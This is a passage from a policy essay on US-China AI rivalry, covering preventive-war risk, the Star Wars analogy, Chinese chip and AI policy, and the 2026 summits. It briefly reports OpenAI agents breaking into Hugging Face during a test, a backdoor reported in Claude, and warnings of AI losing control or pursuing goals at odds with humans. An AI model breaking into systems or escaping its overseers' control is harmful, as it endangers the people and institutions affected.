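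Other writers would rather reduce the fear that leads to sabotage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare to survive the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it first. They would make the AI industry and the armed forces harder to cripple, without trying to win the race or slow it. If a country can come second and remain safe, its chances after the shift are much better than 5%, and it has less reason to attack.

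### How likely a preventive war is

Whether AI could cause a preventive war is the subject of a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They worked through three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They considered four variables, each of which corresponds to something in the numerical example:

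- the size and speed of the expected shift in power, which is the drop from 50% to 5%;
- how well an attack would work, which is the 50%;
- what the attack would cost, which is the 0.1;
- whether the attacker thinks conflict or unbearable demands are coming anyway, which is the assumption that the leader takes everything.

Jervis's quotations from Bismarck show why the fourth variable matters. Bismarck described preventive war as suicide from fear of death, but he also said that no government that regarded a war as inevitable would be foolish enough to let its enemy choose the moment.

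An attack is much less attractive when the variables take realistic values. A Chinese attack on American data centers would risk war with a nuclear power, so its cost would be closer to 0.45 than to 0.1. Covert sabotage would have a lower cost but would probably also achieve less. If it had a 20% chance of success and a cost of 0.05, it would be worth trying only if China put *q* above 63%, even assuming that success would settle the matter permanently. In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, four RAND researchers, including Burdette, listed preventive war among six ways AI could lead to war, and RAND summarized their advice as not to lose sleep over it.

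Burdette and Demelash also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, so the greater danger may come from the country that is ahead. This fits the example. Before anyone has AGI, a weaker state trying to prevent a monopoly has to attack a stronger one while guessing at how important AGI will be. A country that already had AGI would know what it could do, and might be able to stop a rival with little harm to itself.

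This finding is a problem for both versions of the democratic-lead strategy. A government that has promised to stay ahead permanently will face pressure to act when a rival draws close, especially if its officials have described defeat as final. The same beliefs could lead the United States to attack China, although most discussion of provocation concerns a frightened China attacking the United States. A Chinese government that expected an attack would have another reason to speed up its AI development.

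The study poses a problem for anyone who warns the public about powerful AI. In his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) highlights the study's conclusion that preventive attacks are most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. Teaching officials that AI will transform the balance of power could therefore make war more likely. Clark asks whether it is better to inform them thoroughly or mostly avoid the subject. Anthropic has chosen to inform them, and it also tells them which country should win.

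### What Star Wars did to the Soviet Union

Ronald Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed "Star Wars", on March 23, 1983. The program researched weapons, many of them in space, that would shoot down Soviet missiles. It is a useful test of these theories because an American president publicly sought a technological advantage that could have canceled a rival's deterrent.

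Soviet leaders reacted as Jervis's analysis would predict. Reagan presented SDI as protection, but they immediately accused him of trying to escape retaliation for an American first strike. American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet missile defenses, judging in an estimate that year that such defenses would be most valuable against an American force already weakened by an attack.

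What the Soviet Union did next was long a matter of conflicting memories. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, reconstructed the response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the Soviet defense industry. At first, SDI had little effect on Soviet weapons planning. Then, on July 15, 1985, the leadership approved two enormous research programs, one for missile defenses on the ground and the other for weapons in space. On paper, the Soviet effort was comparable in scale to SDI. But much of it consisted of older projects that the defense industry had put under a new heading to protect their funding:

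| Soviet project | What it was | Connection with SDI |
|---|---|---|
| A-135 | Missile defense for Moscow | Approved in 1978; continued |
| Skif | Laser weapon in space | Begun in 1976; sped up in 1985 |
| Kontakt | Anti-satellite rocket launched from aircraft | Response to an American anti-satellite weapon that was not part of SDI |
| Naryad-V | Anti-satellite weapon launched from the ground | New in 1985; one test flight in 1990 |
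| Kamin | Mines in space | New in 1985; probably dropped after 1991 |
| Albatros | Long-range missile with a gliding warhead | Added in 1987 to get past American defenses; warhead tested in 1990 and 2004 |

SDI therefore caused some new programs and sped up others, but it did not create the Soviet space-weapons effort. Its main effect was to help the defense industry win support within the Soviet government for projects the industry already wanted, much as American companies have cited China to support their own requests. Soviet leaders who worried about the consequences had no alternative plan to offer in 1985.

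The Soviet Union soon gave up trying to match SDI and looked for cheap ways to defeat it. A commission of scientists and officials had concluded that prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. On October 14, 1986, the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures, and the following July the military and the defense industry presented plans for decoys, faster-burning missile engines and anti-satellite weapons. Most of the plans relied on proven technology. The Soviet Union never implemented the missile countermeasures, but knowing that it could made its leaders much less worried about SDI.

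Arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union collapsed in late 1983, when American missiles began to arrive in Europe, and the two sides agreed a year later to resume them. Podvig finds that Soviet positions hardly changed in the meantime. He thinks SDI probably made the return to talks harder, although its advocates have long credited it with forcing the Soviet Union to negotiate. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet Union offered far-reaching cuts in its nuclear forces, then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI.

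Reagan had also offered to share the finished system. Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously when the United States would not even share dairy equipment. He was describing a commitment problem, in which the United States could promise to share a decisive technology but had no way to make the promise believable.

Fourteen months later the two countries signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union had stopped insisting on limits to SDI, and Podvig attributes much of this change to Soviet confidence in the countermeasures. The talks had also begun to hold back Soviet weapons. In February 1987 officials removed the weapons experiments from the first Skif spacecraft, partly because the experiments would have undermined the Soviet position in the talks. The spacecraft failed to reach orbit that May, and by September all work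 on its successor had stopped.

Podvig also finds no evidence that SDI measurably strained the Soviet economy, since most of the expensive programs were older and most of the new ones never got beyond paper. In an earlier article, Podvig (2013) called SDI "a major distraction that undermined nuclear disarmament efforts every step of the way." But the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* reports that Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, always felt that it played some role in ending the Cold War. Kataev's papers are better evidence of what the Soviet Union built and when than participants' memories are. They are less conclusive about what Gorbachev was thinking, because they come mainly from one official who dealt with the defense industry.

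The episode partly supports the critics of declared dominance. The announcement strengthened Soviet hard-liners, encouraged work on new weapons and prevented an agreement at Reykjavik, but it did not lead to an attack. The commitment problem can explain why, since war would have been ruinous, the American system was at least 15 years away, and the Soviet Union expected to be able to counter it.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

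The danger of a hasty decision is greater with AI than it was with SDI. SDI never worked, and Soviet leaders could safely wait because they had time to find that out. AI already works, and if it begins to improve itself quickly, a rival might have only months to decide and would not know in advance when those months would come.

Soviet engineers also knew the principles of missile defense, so they could test decoys and engines against them. Nobody can design countermeasures against a superintelligence this way, because its behavior is unknown. Fearon, who contributed to RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), is among those who still expect countermeasures to work. If Chinese officials agree with him, they can be as patient as Soviet officials were.

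Reagan could have traded SDI away at Reykjavik because it was a government weapons program with no customers. AI is a commercial product that hospitals, schools and armies use, and private companies would keep developing it even if no president mentioned dominance. An American president could therefore offer China only limits on some kinds of AI, and would need the companies to comply.

Reagan's stated purpose was also milder than that of today's advocates. He said he wanted to protect people from nuclear missiles, and the Soviet Union inferred the threat. Amodei has written openly of military superiority and of pressing autocracies to accept the coalition's terms. If a program announced as defensive could set back arms control, an announced bid for dominance could plausibly do more damage. But the Soviet Union reacted mostly to what SDI might be able to do, so the wording may matter less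 than this comparison suggests.

The risk of losing control of AI gives rivals a motive for sabotage that SDI did not. Soviet generals had no reason to fear that the United States would lose control of its lasers. A Chinese leader who thought an American lab was about to lose control of a superintelligence might want to stop it even if he completely trusted American intentions. Reassurances about how the United States would use its lead could not remove that motive, but evidence that the lab's safety measures worked might.

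Sabotage that crippled the American labs would also cut off a source of progress for Chinese companies, which learn from American models through distillation and published research. The Soviet Union, by contrast, would have gained nothing from a successful American missile defense. As long as China can stay a few months behind by copying, copying is a much safer way to avoid being left powerless than sabotage.

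## How China has responded

China's AI programs have grown enormously since American leaders said they meant to stay far ahead, but several were already growing before that. The dates matter in judging how much of this growth is a response to the United States, just as they did with the Soviet response to Star Wars. Much of that response consisted of older projects under a new name, which became clear only when a historian checked the dates.

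Three things could have pushed China to do more: American statements, American chip controls, and the promise of AI itself, which would have attracted any large economy. Their effects are hard to separate because Jake Sullivan's speech, the chip controls and ChatGPT all came within three months in 2022.

Under a strict standard, a Chinese step counts as provoked only if it came after an American move, Chinese officials cited that move, and the step departed from earlier plans. The last condition matters most because governments often cite a rival to justify something they already wanted. The standard can miss a real provocation, since a government may react to a threat without saying so.

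| Chinese step | After an American move? | Cites it? | Departs from earlier plans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chip fund and "Made in China 2025" (2014–15) | No | No | Not applicable |
| National AI plan (2017) | No | No | Not applicable |
| Subsidies and pressure to use Chinese chips (since 2022) | Yes | Often, if seldom by name | In urgency, not in aim |
| Open-weight models (since 2023) | Yes | Afterward, in state media | Yes, but companies led the way |
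| AI+ initiative (2024–25) | Yes | No | Very little |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (2025–26) | Yes | By allusion | Partly |

### Plans older than the controls

China's State Council published its national AI plan in July 2017, five years before the chip controls and seven before Amodei wrote about an entente. The plan set 2030 targets of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for the core AI industry and 10 trillion for related industries. In March 2026 China's chief economic planner, Zheng Shanjie, cited a projection of more than 10 trillion yuan in AI-related output by 2030, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The headline figure is the same as in 2017, though officials may now define these industries differently.

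In 2014 Beijing set up a national chip investment fund with about 139 billion yuan. The next year it launched "Made in China 2025", a plan to make the country less dependent on foreign suppliers in ten industries. Anthropic points to both as evidence that China was spending heavily on chips years before the export controls.

Later rounds of the fund are harder to interpret. The second, in 2019, had 204 billion yuan. By then the United States had temporarily cut the phone maker ZTE off from American parts and put Huawei on a trade blacklist. The third, in May 2024, had 344 billion yuan ($47 billion), slightly more than the first two together. The second fund was 47% larger than the first. The same growth would have brought the third to about 300 billion yuan, so the 2022 controls would account for at most 44 billion yuan ($6 billion) of it. This estimate is crude because it extrapolates from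 only two funds, and it leaves out the banks, local governments and companies that supply much of China's chip money.

### What the chip controls changed

American pressure began to shape Chinese policy before the export controls of October 2022. In May 2018, a month after the ban on ZTE, Xi Jinping told scientists that China could not get key technologies by asking, buying or begging for them. The controls made that view much easier to defend.

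The effect of the controls is clearest in the difference between China's last two five-year plans. DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) collects specialists' comments on the plan adopted in March 2026. One of the specialists, Paul Triolo, notes that officials drafted the previous plan before the controls and treated chips and AI as part of ordinary industrial modernization. In the new plan, they write openly of breaking bottlenecks and securing control of critical technologies. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* reports that they also promise "extraordinary measures" for self-reliance.

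Kendra Schaefer, another of the specialists, attributes the plan's concern with waste to the controls. A government with plentiful chips would have less reason to worry about waste. Beijing wants to pool computing power in a national network, stop local officials from building unneeded data centers, and move companies onto large cloud services. China's cloud utilization rate is about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States, which leaves many scarce chips in small, inefficient installations.

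Financial incentives also favor Chinese hardware. The Finance Ministry has proposed that government agencies treat domestic products as 20% cheaper than their actual price when comparing bids. Subsidies have reportedly halved electricity costs for some data centers that use Chinese AI chips. Charles Sun, also writing for DigiChina, argues that the state makes domestic chips the cheapest choice rather than ordering companies to use particular chips. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) describes more direct pressure on AI labs.

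China's drive for self-reliance did not ease when Washington decided to sell it some chips again, which is partial evidence that China was not only reacting to the shortage. *In the shadow of U.S. export controls, China rallies its own chip industry* (Ruwitch, 2025) found the industry still hurrying to stop depending on foreign suppliers in December 2025, as Trump was preparing to loosen the limits. Beijing then held back large imports of the H200.

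This could mean that China wanted its own chips all along, or that the controls left Beijing with a lasting concern that Washington could restore supplies and then cut them off again. Washington's switching between bans and licenses would have reinforced that concern. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the worry that American imports would slow self-sufficiency. This suggests that some in the industry expect to buy foreign chips while developing Chinese ones.

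Chinese state media say the controls have backfired. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) reports that after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, the news agency Xinhua wrote that sanctions only force Chinese firms to innovate. Anthropic suspects that such claims are meant to influence American policymakers, which is plausible because Beijing would like the controls lifted whether or not they work. Engineers on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

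Investors have more reason to be honest, because they lose money if they are wrong. After the American rule of November 2026 against renting chips abroad, shares in China's AI chip supply chain surged, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026). Investors evidently expected the rule to send customers to Chinese suppliers. But a chipmaker with a captive market can profit even if its chips aren't good. Chinese analysts quoted by Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, expected the curbs both to limit access to advanced computing power and to speed the switch to domestic chips.

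### How far the chip drive has got

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Because each chip is much weaker than Nvidia's, the 2026 output would have the computing power of 880,000 of Nvidia's older H100s, compared with 23 million H100 equivalents for Nvidia.

High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory instead. Epoch AI estimates that another third rely on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and that the stockpile will run out by the end of the year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. So the controls may have made China more determined to make its own chips while keeping it from making good ones.

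Beijing plans to make many more advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* describes a goal of raising advanced chip production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and to half a million by 2030. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put the 2026 capacity of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, at 60,000 wafers a month. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips in Inner Mongolia, about half the chips of that type that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

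China's planned spending on computing is large but smaller than America's. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, puts it at $532 billion over five years, or about $106 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026 alone, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. If Hart's figure is right, China plans to spend each year about a sixth of what these four companies have announced for 2026. That is a modest budget for a country trying to win a race to superintelligence, although a shortage of chips may be limiting how much China can usefully spend.

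### Adoption at home, open models abroad

The AI+ initiative aims to spread AI through industry, public services and government. It first appeared in the government's annual work report in 2024. In August 2025, the State Council issued detailed guidance that set a goal of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The initiative takes its name and method from "Internet Plus", a 2015 program that did the same for online services, so it can be explained without an American declaration.

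AI is much more prominent in Chinese planning than it was. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the 2026 plan, up from six in the 2021 plan, though AI Safety in China uses a different method and counts 30 in the new plan. But ChatGPT and DeepSeek both appeared between the two plans, and the Chinese government would probably not have ignored them even if Washington had said nothing.

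The chip shortage only partly explains China's open-weight models. Alibaba was following an American example when it began releasing the weights of its Qwen models in August 2023, weeks after Meta had done the same with Llama 2. The shortage then added a reason to continue. Sun argues that when computing power is scarce, it makes sense for a company to give its model away and compete on efficiency. Officials began backing the practice after it had succeeded, and in his 2026 work report Premier Li Qiang promised support for open-source communities.

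American Affairs argues that Beijing may sincerely think spreading AI matters more than having the best model, and warns American readers against seeing the strategy as a mere fallback. Schaefer, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, thinks cheap open models give China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. Pursuing that dependence would be a bid for influence in its own right, much like David Sacks's hope that the world will run on American technology.

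### Whether Beijing is racing toward superintelligence

American officials who say that China will race regardless usually mean a race to AGI or superintelligence. In September 2025, The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* argued that no such race was under way. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was near, and its leaders had not made AGI a national target. Kyle Chan, a China specialist, told Congress much the same in April 2026, saying that Chinese policymakers and most of the industry were competing on efficiency, adoption and robotics, partly because chips were scarce.

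The 2026 plan fits this view. In it, Beijing promises only to explore paths toward "general artificial intelligence", a Chinese term that can also mean general-purpose AI. The government's work report, which sets priorities for one year, does not mention AGI. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina infers that officials consider AGI worth researching but not urgent.

There is also good evidence on the other side. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said openly that he wants to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, also talks about AGI. The new plan supports exploring the construction of ultra-large computing clusters. Chorzempa finds its language about winning "the strategic initiative" and storming "heavily fortified positions" strikingly similar to that of the American AI Action Plan.

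China's emphasis on robots and factories is compatible with a bid for AGI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a Chinese school of thought in which machines reach human-level intelligence by acting in the physical world and learning from the results. For those who hold this view, putting AI into robots is AGI research as well as industrial policy.

Evidence of a race grew during 2026, mainly at companies. By November, Chinese lab leaders were discussing recursive self-improvement in public. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). These companies now seem to jacquesthibs to take human-level AI seriously, but not machines far beyond it.

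In mid-November the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, though the article did not propose slowing AI development.

The claim that China is racing to build superintelligence was weak in 2025 and is somewhat stronger now, but it fits several companies better than it fits the government. A government that fears losing control of AI might restrain those companies or try to build superintelligence first.

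### How Chinese readers took the declared strategy

China's science ministry responded through its newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, on May 30, 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic published its paper on 2028. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) dismissed the paper as lobbying by a company with high prices that feared cheaper rivals. The reporters wrote that Anthropic wanted to belittle Chinese labs, use political power against competitors and win sales abroad, and they advised it to cut its prices.

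What the newspapers left out is more revealing. They did not call for China to build superintelligence first, and they hardly discussed the claim that democracies should set the rules. Officials may have been more worried in private than the coverage showed. But Beijing passed up an obvious opportunity to use the paper to rally the country for a race, which suggests it did not want to.

Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found many security bugs, caused more alarm. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic said that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. The most important reply came from Li Yan, a senior official at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) objected that Anthropic had given the model only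 to selected American companies and the American and British governments. He called this "an exclusive AI club" and concluded that independent Chinese technology had become a fundamental national interest.

Anthropic said it had restricted the model to prevent misuse, a precaution that critics of an AI race would normally welcome. Li saw the restriction as an attempt to preserve American superiority. Anthropic's public support for a commanding lead made it easier to interpret the decision that way, but the model's abilities would have alarmed Chinese security officials anyway.

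Chinese commentators also doubt the strategy's moral claims. According to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, Chinese audiences took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and weapons as evidence that American talk of democratic AI was about competitive advantage. Chinese outlets answered the complaints about distillation with "the thief crying thief", since Anthropic had trained its models on data it took from the internet without permission.

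Most readers in China never saw the full argument for a democratic lead. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports a study of 61 Chinese articles and posts about four well-known American works, including Aschenbrenner's series and Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. Rivalry with China was central to all four works, but only 43% of the Chinese pieces mentioned it, and only 18% of those about Amodei's essay did. One translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities", and another left out the paragraph that singles out the party as a threat. The researcher attributes this to self-censorship and readers' greater interest in technology.

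This makes it less likely that the essays have stirred up public pressure in China for a race. But officials and their advisers can read the originals, and their estimates of American intentions matter most.

Chinese officials respond more sharply to American actions than to American essays. In the summer of 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies after the release of Kimi K3, and China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism". In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) describes such exchanges as a possible cycle of escalation. She also mentions that Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude after a Chinese government database reported a backdoor in it.

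### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's most visible diplomatic answer to American leadership in AI is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai on July 26, 2025, three days after the Trump administration published *Winning the Race*. He warned delegates of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. China had probably begun planning the organization earlier, since three days is too little time to design one and Xi had launched a Global AI Governance Initiative with similar principles in October 2023.

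On July 16, 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of an AI governance organization headquartered in Shanghai. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that the members include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. The organization is independent of the United Nations, although Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Its stated purpose is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair for all humanity.

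Xi spoke at the opening of the World AI Conference the next day. He said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", almost certainly meaning the United States, though the full text does not name it (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He also opposed "placing one country's security over that of others". He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, regional centers for applying AI, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

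Xi gave safety a prominent place and mentioned loss of control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that this was his first known reference to loss of control specifically in connection with AI. She cautioned that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology.

Li proposed the organization five months before the State Department launched Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative. The Center for American Progress calls the organization Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, but the timing suggests it did not start as one. Competition with Washington is still part of its purpose. Schaefer describes it as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to bring poorer countries onto Chinese technology. She doubts it will amount to much unless a broader range of countries joins.

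Indonesia and Brazil, two of the founding members, are democracies, which complicates the idea of a contest between democracies and autocracies. In November the United States put both on its list of countries that need licenses for advanced chips. Nothing suggests that it did so because of their membership. But a country that cannot count on American chips has good reason to keep the option of Chinese ones, and Amodei's coalition would need countries like these.

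### Would China have done the same anyway?

*Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) traces China's approach to AI to its long habit of using science to drive development and build the state. Chinese industrial policy in other fields supports this reading. The 2026 plan also gives special support to humanoid robots, nuclear fusion and brain-computer interfaces. China added about 950 gigawatts of solar capacity in five years, far more than its planners had promised, without a foreign blockade to drive it. Given this record in other industries, China would have invested heavily in AI whatever Washington said.

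Triolo makes the opposite case in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), arguing that chip controls and talk of a decisive strategic advantage turned the AI arms race into a self-fulfilling prophecy. He also cites Huawei's effort to rebuild the entire chip supply chain inside China as a sign that Chinese companies are hard to slow down. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, warns in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that the controls may speed up the growth of a Chinese chip industry that later controls cannot affect. If AI takes a decade or more to transform economies and armies, as Ding expects, that harm could outweigh the benefit of a few years of delay.

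Triolo makes a much stronger case that export controls drove China's policy than that talk of a decisive advantage did. He wrote that officials in Beijing knew of the idea but had probably not thought through its implications. If so, it can hardly have driven their policy.

The export controls changed Chinese chip policy, mostly by making an old goal urgent. The promise of AI explains the AI+ initiative better than anything Washington did. No major Chinese program meets all three conditions for having been caused by an American speech. The new organization comes closest, but it builds on an initiative that was already two years old.

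Statements may still have helped one side win arguments inside the government, which this standard cannot detect. Soviet weapons designers used Reagan's speech to protect their budgets, and in Li's article a Chinese security expert used Mythos to argue for self-reliance. It is unknown whether such arguments changed any decision in Beijing. China would also interpret the controls in light of the speeches, since a chip ban meant to keep weapons from an army is less threatening than one meant to secure dominance.

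Several kinds of evidence could separate the two readings:

- Internal budgets from before and after a particular American statement would show whether it changed any plans. Kataev's papers did this for the Soviet Union, but only after the country had collapsed.
- If the United States sold China good chips reliably for several years and Beijing still paid companies to avoid them, the wish for independence would no longer look like a simple reaction to scarcity.
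- A state project that gave one lab a large share of the country's chips would be a real break with current policy. If it followed an American declaration, and no technical breakthrough explained it, the critics' case would be much stronger.
- The work report due in March 2027 could adopt AGI as a goal for the first time. Language about American dominance would suggest provocation, whereas language about productivity would suggest that Beijing had simply become convinced of the technology.

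## Whether the strategy rules out cooperation with China

Supporters of a democratic lead expect it to persuade Beijing to negotiate, because a government that is behind has the most to gain from limits on the country that is ahead. Critics expect a declared bid for dominance to keep Beijing from negotiating, because Chinese leaders will suspect that the United States proposes limits only to hold China back. By the end of 2026, American and Chinese officials had been talking about AI on and off for three years, so both predictions can be compared with the record of those talks.

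### Talks under Biden

The United States and China both attended the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and signed its declaration, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but promised nothing specific. China sent a vice minister even though the United States had tightened its chip export controls two weeks earlier. China did not join the smaller group of governments that agreed on the second day to test new models with the leading companies.

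Later that month Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

In November 2024, at a summit in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the most concrete result of US-China cooperation on AI during Biden's presidency. It required little of either side, since neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine, and neither could check that the other was keeping its word. The agreement came three weeks after Biden signed his memorandum on keeping the lead in AI, and about two weeks before his government restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, also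 to stay ahead.

### Three summits in one year

The Trump administration held no official AI talks with China in its first year, and relations looked poor just before Trump flew to Beijing in May 2026. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI. The State Department had also sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces.

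The two governments agreed to talk about AI anyway. Scott Bessent told CNBC (2026) that they would set up a protocol on best practices so that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models." Anthropic's Mythos model had recently exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and American officials feared what criminals or terrorists could do with such a model. Washington had also cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, according to The Daily Signal. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the visit with moving AI "into a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue", while specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

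Officials took up AI again on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places these talks within wider consultations on trade. The summit then produced two agreements on AI:

- a Super Intelligence Dialogue, in which the two governments exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November;
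- a direct channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The two governments announced the dialogue and incident channel in nearly identical words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. However, the White House wrote "super intelligence" and said both countries had agreed to use the term, while China's State Council wrote "AI" throughout. Trump and Xi also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes Kratsios's warning that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

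The White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. The channel could still matter a great deal. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that summer. If they had broken into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would have had to guess whether it was an accident or an American attack, and a prompt call might have settled the question.

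But the caller would have to admit that an American company had lost control of a model, and Chinese officials would have to answer the call and believe the admission. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On November 10, Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York what Washington wanted from the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, keep human judgment in command of the technology, and alert each other promptly to serious incidents, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He described the task as reconciling "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership" and said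 Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that he made no commitment to slow AI development.

Two months earlier, Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as quoted in Gonzalez's *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026). The two views are compatible as long as the dialogue avoids anything that might end the US lead, as all three of his items do. At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, asked both countries to put cooperation first and manage their differences, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026).

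Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington announced its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through other countries. Trump told NBC afterward that they both thought it good to have "minimum guardrails" on AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

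Bessent described a more specific result the next day. He said that under the agreement, AI should not act autonomously in major military actions and people must be "involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

This agreement covers far more than the 2024 one, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. Bessent spoke at one point of "any" military decision and at others of "major" operations. Even the word "involved" is loose, since it could describe a soldier who takes five seconds to approve a list of targets drawn up by AI and so has little control. Xinhua left the agreement out of its report, so the public evidence for it is mainly Bessent's description.

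None of the three summits produced any limit on how fast either country develops AI or how capable its models may become. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December. By early December, neither government seemed to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or a date for opening the channel. The discussion in Shenzhen may have been the exchange due in November.

### China's conditions and an American wish list

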